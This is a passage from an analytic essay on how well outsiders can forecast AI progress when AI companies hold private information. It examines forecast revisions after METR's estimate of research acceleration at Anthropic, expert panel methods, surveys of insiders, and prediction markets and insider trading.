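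In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) attributes his early misses to two mistakes. He set his forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, without inside access, and his forecasts improved. Technical experts also underestimated progress. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median date was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

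### The revisions of November 2026

These misses concerned results that became public. The speedup AI gives to research inside a company is a harder case, because no outsider can measure it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, regularly publishes its expected dates and its reasons for changing them. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the group's well-known scenario of rapid AI development, *AI 2027*, against events. It found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%.

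In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change was based on public evidence, namely new models and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed.

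On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest reason for a drastic revision of their forecasts. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They also extended the trend in an Anthropic graph of how far the company had automated its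 research tasks, and the result pointed to late 2027.

Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reported the new forecasts in *‘I was seriously wrong’* two weeks after METR's publication and linked them to AI speeding up research.

So forecasts did jump after a disclosure, as we would expect if outsiders had lacked private information. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" He thinks forecasts jumped because people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

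Much in the public record supports him. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with a historical 210. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its index of model ability was rising much faster than before. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration. In August, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anyone who believed that statement had reason to give a factor of 1.7 much more than a 4% chance.

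METR's report did add something, however. Outsiders could see that progress had sped up, but they had no good way to tell how much of the speedup AI had caused, because Anthropic had withheld the details behind the jump in its index. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and formed their own view of the cause. They also saw a private version of the August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic considered it plausible in that version that the factor did exceed 2. The public version left out that doubt.

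METR also checked the companies' claims. A company has reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to play it down to regulators, so outsiders who discounted its statements were not necessarily misreading them. Those statements deserved more weight once an evaluator with access had broadly confirmed them. Part of the jump in November therefore came because outsiders had better grounds to believe what they had already heard. This doesn't fit either explanation neatly, and we can't tell from this episode how much each contributed.

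The new forecasts may not be better than the old ones. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that one of METR's main estimates, 1.9 from Anthropic's own index, falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes models from all developers. Forecasters overshot after o3 and may have done so again. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

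### Putting a price on a missing finding

Forecasters can also say in advance how much a disclosure would change their minds. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The two organizations asked them whether AI progress would at least triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow at least as much in those two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

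METR reports a median of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. The organisers then asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The Brier score turns such answers into a price. Suppose a finding has probability r and would raise a forecast by d. Since today's forecast should be the average of the forecasts one would make after learning either answer, the opposite finding must lower it by rd/(1 − r). Learning the answer then reduces the expected Brier score by

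value of the finding = rd²/(1 − r)

If the superforecasters thought the month-long result had a 25% chance, they would move from 8% to 18% on hearing that AI had succeeded, and to 4.7% on hearing that it had not. Their expected score would improve by about 4.5%, from 0.0736 to 0.0703. With the same 25% chance, the experts' expected score would improve by 1/400 as much, because the improvement depends on the square of how far the forecast moves. The 25% is only an illustration, and group medians may not follow this rule exactly.

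A regulator could use such answers to decide what to ask companies for. In the pilot, both groups thought they would learn little from a score above human level on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected AI to reach it by 2027. A company's disclosure of that score would therefore be of little use. Results from month-long projects would be much more informative, at least to people who started out sceptical.

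No finding about AI research led the superforecasters and the experts to agree on what would happen to society. Asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters gave median probabilities below 0.5% for each, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The groups disagreed about how the world would respond, which companies do not know either. The pilot had only eighteen participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that any of its numbers are right.

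### Questions that only the firm can settle

Forecasters cannot be scored on a question if nobody outside the company can establish the answer. AI Digest had this problem when it asked people in a survey whether OpenAI would raise the danger level it assigned to its own models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, and the organisers had to void that question. OpenAI raised the level in the other three. The crowd had put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because OpenAI sets these levels itself, people were forecasting how the company would rate its models as well as what the models could do.

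This can make the scores misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 70% chance that the company would announce it if so. The forecaster should then give an announcement a 42% chance. If the model has the ability and the company says nothing, the question resolves as "no" and the forecaster scores 0.176. Someone who considered the ability unlikely and said 10% scores 0.01. The person with the worse understanding of the model gets the better score, so an organiser who later gives more weight to forecasters with better scores will favour that person.

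One way to settle a forecasting question is to appoint a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The 2025 pilot left comparisons between very different models to a hypothetical panel of experts. Such questions have an answer in principle, but a judge who sees only public evidence will miss a system that a company keeps secret. Benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two newer rivals that might have done better had no score.

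A judge with inside access would help more. METR's assessment comes closest to resolving the question of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. However, METR stresses that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to read it. A tournament could name an evaluator like METR in advance and agree to accept its estimate. Forecasters would then receive a score, but they would have to take the evidence behind it on trust.

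## Does it help to put insiders on expert panels?

Outsiders cannot supply a fact that none of them knows, so the obvious remedy is to ask people who work at the companies. The organisers of an expert panel can include an insider who knows the fact. They then depend on the insider to share it and on the other members to recognise that it is more reliable than their own guesses.

### How panels combine answers

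In an open meeting, confident speakers can dominate and junior members may defer to senior ones. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately and give their reasons. The facilitator then sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and main arguments, and the experts can revise their answers. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the median of the final answers and how much disagreement remains.

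Delphi spreads knowledge through the reasons people give, so it works less well when an insider gives none. Suppose ten outsiders put the chance that a company has an unannounced model at about 20%, and one employee who has used the model says 95%. The median is still about 20%. In the next round, the outsiders see that somebody strongly disagrees, but without an argument they have little reason to change their estimates.

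Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a method that weights experts by tested accuracy instead. The experts answer the real questions along with "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss twice, once on each side, scores about 0.83, and one whose ranges miss five times scores about 0.014. Cooke multiplies this score by another for how narrow the ranges are, so if these two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets nearly 60 times the weight of the second. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight.

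This rewards people who know the limits of their knowledge, who may not be the people with inside information. A careful outsider could easily outweigh an overconfident employee. To find out who has useful inside knowledge, the organisers would need seed questions that test it. They could ask about results due to appear in a company's next system card, seal the answers and score them when the card is published. That would not work for facts the company never publishes.

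### Choosing between experts when one cannot show the evidence

A legislator who hears two experts disagree usually has no panel scores to go by. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He considered five kinds of evidence: each side's arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

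Even when both experts speak freely, laypeople struggle to use their arguments to decide which one to believe. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that laypeople cannot tell for themselves whether they are true. But laypeople can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply, this is some evidence that the first knows more.

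Confidentiality undermines that test. An insider who stays silent under questioning may have no answer or may be forbidden to give it, and the audience cannot tell which. An insider can also say "you would agree if you had seen our results", which nobody outside can rebut. In Goldman's usual case, the rival expert understands the evidence and can point out its flaws for the layperson. When a company keeps its results secret, the rival has not seen them either, and so is also a layperson on this point.

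Counting experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an insider has an 80% chance of saying that a model has a dangerous ability if it does, and a 20% chance of saying so if it doesn't. If someone starts out thinking the ability is 50% likely, one such statement should raise that to 80%. A second insider who ran separate tests and agrees should raise it to 94%. But if the second insider is just as likely to repeat the first one's claim whether it is true or false, the probability should stay at 80%. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is false in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, several colleagues who all rely on one internal memo provide little more evidence than one of them would.

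Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a layperson. Laypeople can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but on the day anyone in the right place can check it. Similarly, once a model is released, outsiders can check an employee's earlier claims about what it can do. Employees could build a track record this way, but not on training methods or other matters that stay secret for years.

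### What five groups expected

If employees of AI companies know much more than other people about where AI is going, their forecasts should differ noticeably from other people's. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and February 2026 in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked five groups how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI's abilities at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted them. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

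| Group | Final sample | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts (27 in industry, 25 in policy research) | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public gave the rapid scenario the highest average probability, only 5.5 percentage points above the superforecasters, who gave it the lowest. Opinions varied much more within each group, so a person's group was of little use in predicting what they expected. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20% for the rapid scenario and from 16.5% to 60% for the slow one.

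All four groups' median forecasts for economic growth over the five years to 2030 were between 2.4% and 2.5% a year. The groups differed more when asked to assume rapid progress and look ahead to 2050, with a median of 5.3% among AI experts and 3.5% among economists.

Most of the economists' uncertainty was about how the economy would respond to AI. When Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source, differences between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for only 5.1%. Knowing for certain whether progress would be rapid would therefore reduce the economists' typical error, on average, only from about 1.49 percentage points to 1.46. An insider with perfect foresight about AI abilities would do little to help an economist forecast growth, but would greatly help a regulator decide how to treat the next model.

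The groups differed far more in their policy preferences than in their forecasts. Among the public, 57.1% supported a federal job guarantee, but only 13.7% of the economists did. More than two thirds of every group supported retraining for displaced workers. Better forecasts would not necessarily close the gap on job guarantees, since some of it may come from different views about what the state owes people.

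A larger panel showed much the same pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) set out a plan to survey experts, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 57 of them from industry. Panellists surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's participants had, but made similar economic forecasts.

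The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and a further 35% that it would matter more. Superforecasters gave 34% and 31.5%. Both groups expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

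They also forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts had no obvious advantage on this question. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

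The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government would restrict a model's release.

### Why the forecasts are so alike

One explanation is that private information has little bearing on these questions. A company's test results don't show how quickly hospitals will buy its products or how voters will react. Some questions also exclude private information by design. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system, so one that a company kept for its own staff would not count. This explanation is convincing for forecasts of the economy in 2030 or 2050, but less so for forecasts of AI abilities later the same year, where early access to a model should help.

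Insiders may also know something relevant but feel unable to use it. An anonymous probability estimate reveals less than a document would, but a cautious employee may still give the same estimate as any well-read outsider. The surveys cannot detect this, because an employee who conceals a fact can give the same number as one who doesn't know it.

The people who took part may not have been the ones with inside knowledge. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, and people working long hours on an unreleased model may not have had time for it. The industry group included people who apply frontier models as well as those who build them. Most of the industry invitations went to staff at the 30 best-funded private AI companies in a business database, only a few of which build frontier models. The results also pooled industry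 staff with policy researchers. With 27 industry participants, a real difference of several percentage points from the economists could be hard to distinguish from chance.

People in all the groups probably also drew on many of the same sources. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently and suspect that participants stayed too close to it. The study therefore shows that a broad sample of industry staff has roughly the same expectations as other people. It provides much less evidence about the few people who know what a particular company has in its lab, and a panel that needs their knowledge would have to recruit them deliberately.

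### Insiders as witnesses

An expert panel can fail even with the right members if they misjudge what they see. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to establish that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not replace its researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

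In its original review, METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to the framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 people had said no, a random sample of that size would be compatible with up to 17% of staff disagreeing. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

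Reported personal speed-ups have grown with each model. According to a post quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median twofold speed-up from Opus 4.5, with a mean above threefold. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that 130 employees surveyed in March 2026 reported a median fourfold speed-up from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Staff polled in October 2026 reported a personal speed-up of about twelvefold, while METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

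These last two figures need not conflict, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers may spend the time they save on less valuable work. On the curve implied by Anthropic's April estimates, a real twelvefold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6. But a panel that mistook the staff's estimate for a measure of progress would overstate progress by a factor of about six.

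Counting output doesn't settle the matter either. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

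In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably among them, so the new trial likely understates the benefit. METR believes that AI was by then speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but it could not measure the effect reliably.

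The wording of the question also matters. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Organisers should therefore ask insiders what they observed, such as which experiments a model completed without help and when, and leave estimates of overall progress to people who can combine many such observations.

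METR depends on staff testimony too. Its assessment of Anthropic drew on employee surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR could compare what people said with internal performance data, which a panel working from public evidence could not do.

### Contracts, shares and loyalty

A panel member from a frontier developer typically has a confidentiality agreement, which may allow them to discuss AI in general but not to answer the panel's most important question. If only one member works at a given company, anonymity also gives them little protection, because an unusually confident forecast about that company's next release suggests who wrote it. Former employees have fewer ties, but some obligations can outlast the job, and their information goes out of date.

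Employees also often own shares in their company, which gives them a stake in how investors and regulators see its models. An employee might therefore sincerely overrate a model's usefulness and underrate its risks. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole difference. But the gap is large enough that a panel should ask members to disclose what they own.

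Loyalty is harder to declare than a financial interest. People who work closely together tend to trust each other's intentions, and those who lose that trust may leave, so current staff may not be representative of everyone who has seen the evidence. A panel could partly correct for this by recruiting current and former employees as well as staff of rival companies, and comparing the answers they give before talking to each other.

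### Finding the minority that knows

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) devised a method for cases where most people are wrong and a minority knows better. Organisers ask everyone what the answer is and what share of the other participants will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. If 65% say yes, and respondents on average expect 75% to say yes, then "no" gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so it wins despite being in the minority.

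The method works because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others will be misled. Suppose those who say yes expect 80% of people to say yes, while those who say no expect 66% to. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 66, or about 75%. The uninformed majority's prediction is too high because they don't anticipate how many people know better. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the experts or the experts to explain their answers.

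That makes the method attractive for people who cannot show their evidence. But suppose a company has an unannounced model, and 950 outsiders and 50 employees who know about it answer a poll on whether it exists. Of the outsiders, 30% say yes because of rumours, and they expect 30% of all participants to say yes. The employees correctly predict the result. The method's answer then depends on how the employees vote.

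| What the 50 employees do | Actual "yes" | Predicted "yes" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say yes | 33.5% | 30.2% | Yes, correctly |
| All stay away | 30.0% | 30.0% | Neither |
| All repeat the company's denial | 28.5% | 29.9% | No, wrongly |

If the employees stay away, everyone else would vote and predict the same way whether or not the model existed, so the difference between votes and predictions carries no information about the model. If employees repeat the denial, "no" becomes surprisingly popular and the method selects the false answer. In this example, more than 15 of the 50 employees must tell the truth for the method to select "yes". In practice nearly all of them must, because with about a thousand participants chance can easily shift the result by a percentage point or two. A single honest employee would raise the "yes" vote by less than a tenth of a point.

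## Do market prices bring out what AI firms know?

Panels and polls offer insiders little or no reward for reporting what they know, while a market lets them profit from it. Someone who knows that a share is worth more than its price can make money by buying it, and the buying pushes the price up. Other people can then infer that somebody has good news, even though the buyer has published nothing. This helps the public only if insiders are allowed to trade, other people will trade with them, and the secret affects what the share or contract will pay.

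### How a secret moves a price

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), the economist Albert Kyle worked out how much of an insider's knowledge a price reveals. In his simplest model, people trade a share once. An insider knows what the share will turn out to be worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell the insider's orders from the rest. They set the price at the share's expected value given that total.

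Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the share's value as outsiders see it before trading, and σ_u the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders, which average zero. Kyle showed that for each share of net buying, the market maker raises the price by

λ = σ_v/(2σ_u)

The price responds more to orders when the insider might know something important (a large σ_v) and less when there is a lot of random trading to hide the insider's orders (a large σ_u).

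Suppose outsiders expect the share to be worth $100, with σ_v = $10 and σ_u = 1,000 shares. Then λ is $0.005, so net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by $5. The insider learns that the share is worth $120. Buying x shares raises the price by $0.005x on average, so the insider expects a profit of x(20 − 0.005x), which is largest at 2,000 shares. The average price is then $110, halfway to the true value, and the expected profit is $20,000. The price is $105 if the noise traders sell 1,000 shares and $115 if they buy 1,000.

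The insider holds back because a larger order would reveal more. In equilibrium, the insider's orders vary exactly as much as the noise traders' do, so half of the variance in total orders comes from the insider's information. Trading therefore halves the market's uncertainty about the share's value, measured by variance. In the example, the standard deviation falls from $10 to $7.07.

Prices reveal more when insiders compete. If n insiders know the same fact and trade separately, the share of the variance that remains is 1/(n + 1), which is a fifth with four insiders and a tenth with nine. Kyle also showed that a single insider who can trade continuously until the truth comes out will have moved the price to the true value by then. Market prices could therefore reveal nearly everything that a group of employees knew, if they traded.

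Whether insiders trade depends on their expected profit, which comes from noise traders' losses. Averaged over everything the insider might learn, that profit is σ_vσ_u/2, or $5,000 in the example. If the insider also faces an expected penalty of $8,000 for trading, they do better by not trading, and the price reflects none of their information. Random trading would have to exceed 1,600 shares for the expected profit to exceed the penalty. A market on an obscure question about a company's safety tests would attract few casual traders, so insiders would have little reason to risk the penalty.

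Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices revealed everything anyone knew, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would have nothing to reveal. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to repay the people who do the research. A company's employees learn its secrets through their work at no extra cost, while outsiders have to pay to count data centres or test models, and they earn less from what they learn if employees have already traded.

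### Bets on AI companies

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 30%. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest platforms, people can bet on when a company will release a model or which company's model will top a public leaderboard. A test result that a company never publishes cannot settle a bet or a forecasting question, so these markets mostly reveal early what would soon have become public anyway.

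Market prices do not always bring out what people at AI firms know. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, on 6 September 2026 Polymarket's price implied an 88.5% chance that Anthropic would list its shares on a stock exchange by 31 October. Anthropic listed on 19 November. About one in nine forecasts made with that confidence should fail, so a single miss proves little. But staff, bankers and lawyers were working on the listing, and either they did not trade on what they knew or they did not yet know about the delay.

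Some AI company staff appear to have traded. OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the same report on an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. The analysis flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as account age and bet size. The count is only a rough guide, because a new account with a large winning bet may belong to a lucky enthusiast rather than an employee.

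On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against a software engineer who had allegedly won about $1.2 million on Polymarket by using Google's confidential search data, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). The bets were about which people would top Google's yearly search rankings, not about AI. The case is still a warning to AI researchers, because Google is a frontier developer and the engineer lived in Switzerland, which some employees may have thought was beyond the reach of US law.

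### Who may trade

American law allows some traders to know more than others. A wheat farmer, for example, may trade wheat futures while knowing how his own harvest is going. But the law forbids people to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it, and an employee who bets on an employer's secrets usually breaches such a duty. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the Commodity Exchange Act covers contracts on federally regulated exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces that act, filed its own civil complaint against the Google engineer. According to Fortune (2026), the US attorney whose office brought the criminal charges told corporate insiders that the old rule against profiting from confidential business information also applied to these markets.

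The platforms have become stricter as well. Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provided a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. By August 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) described prediction markets as firmly opposed to such trading. Kalshi bans it, checks customers' identities, reports all trades to the CFTC daily and refers suspicious ones for investigation. Its staff compare customers' names with employment records and lists of campaign workers, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first three months of 2026, while members of Congress threatened tougher rules.

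Enforcement is hardest when bets are small. In October, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) described a few small bets on an unlikely candidate who then got the job. An AI researcher who bet a few hundred dollars on a release date would be hard to distinguish from a fan. But such a bet would barely move the price, so the public would learn little from it.

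### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop prediction markets, wants insiders to trade because, as Hong quotes him, "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions". In the example of Kyle's model, if the insider stays out, the price remains at $100 on average although the share is worth $120, and anyone who relies on the price makes a worse decision. A ban on insider trading protects people who trade for fun, but makes the price less informative for everyone who uses it. Without a ban, an employer that wants to keep a secret can still forbid its staff to bet, and fire them if they do.

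The usual objection to insider trading is that it is unfair, because the insider profits from somebody else's loss. Hanson could answer that nobody has to bet, and that people who bet on a company's plans should expect to bet against someone who knows them. But if outsiders stop betting for that reason, insiders have nobody to profit from. Fewer outsiders will do research, too, if they expect to lose to employees. Hong reports an estimate by law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that traders whose bets looked suspicious won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million at the expense of the people betting against them.

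Bets can also reveal information to the wrong people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, looked for Polymarket accounts that had made large bets on unlikely events, meaning at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that the group identified 566 accounts, which were typically new, placed a lucrative bet, cashed out and disappeared. Of these, 152 had bet on military events, winning 97.2% of the time on average and $8 million in total. A search for accounts that cashed out tends to find winners, so the win rate probably overstates how many belonged to insiders. But luck alone would rarely produce a win rate close to that at those odds.

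Hours before the United States began bombing Iran, one of these accounts bet on American military action, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. To see why copying can be profitable, suppose a contract trades at 20 cents, half of all suspicious bets come from people who know the answer, and the other half win 20% of the time. Then 60% of suspicious bets will win, so copying one at any price below 60 cents makes money on average. A foreign intelligence agency can do the same calculation. In a separate case, US prosecutors charged a special forces soldier with betting on the raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The soldier pleaded not guilty.

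These cases support Hanson's claim that insiders' bets carry information, but they also show that market prices reveal it to anyone who looks. A surge of bets on the early release of an AI model would alert rival firms as well as the public. If people could bet on whether a company's next model will find serious flaws in widely used software, criminals would learn from the price too.

People can also manipulate these markets. An employee who helps to set a release date could bet on a delay and then cause one, and a company could buy contracts on its own success to impress investors. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that the second kind of manipulation may do no lasting harm, because better-informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator. But when the question concerns a company's secrets, the better-informed people are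 mostly its own staff, and the law forbids them to trade.

Betting could even make insiders less willing to speak. An employee who has found a problem and wants to bet on it can profit only until others learn of it, so they have a reason to wait before telling anyone. The case for letting AI staff trade the contracts now on offer seems weak, because the public would gain a few days' notice of a product launch while the company would lose some control over its secrets. The case would be stronger if a contract paid out on an outside evaluator's findings, because the public could then learn about risks from the price before the evaluator published. The evaluator's staff and anyone who could influence the findings would have to stay out of that market.

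### Why private ownership muted the signal

Share prices have an advantage over prediction markets because a share's value depends on everything that affects the company's future profits, without anyone having to write a question about it. But until 2026, most leading AI developers had no public share price. A private company sells shares in occasional funding rounds, often to investors who have seen confidential figures, and nobody else learns much between rounds. Critics also cannot easily bet against the company, because they have no shares to borrow and sell.

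Anthropic limited outside trading in its shares while it was private. According to IG (2026), it warned eight trading platforms in May 2026 that they were not authorised to deal in its shares and that it would treat such deals as invalid. A funding round had valued the company at about $965 billion, but sceptics had no open market in which to dispute that figure.

That has partly changed. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares ended their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI was still private, and the forecasting company FutureSearch says OpenAI postponed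 its listing until 2027 because of volatile markets.

Even when an AI developer's parent company is listed, the parent's share price can reveal little about the developer. If the AI business makes up a tenth of the parent's value, news that cuts that business's value by 20% should lower the parent's share price by only 2%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily fall. Google's and xAI's parents have large businesses besides frontier AI, whereas Anthropic has little else.

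Sales by staff are also hard to interpret. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Someone who has spent years earning shares in a private company may sell simply to buy a house. Most such sales are noise, in Kyle's terms. Employees who sell because of confidential information are breaking the law.

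### What interest rates imply

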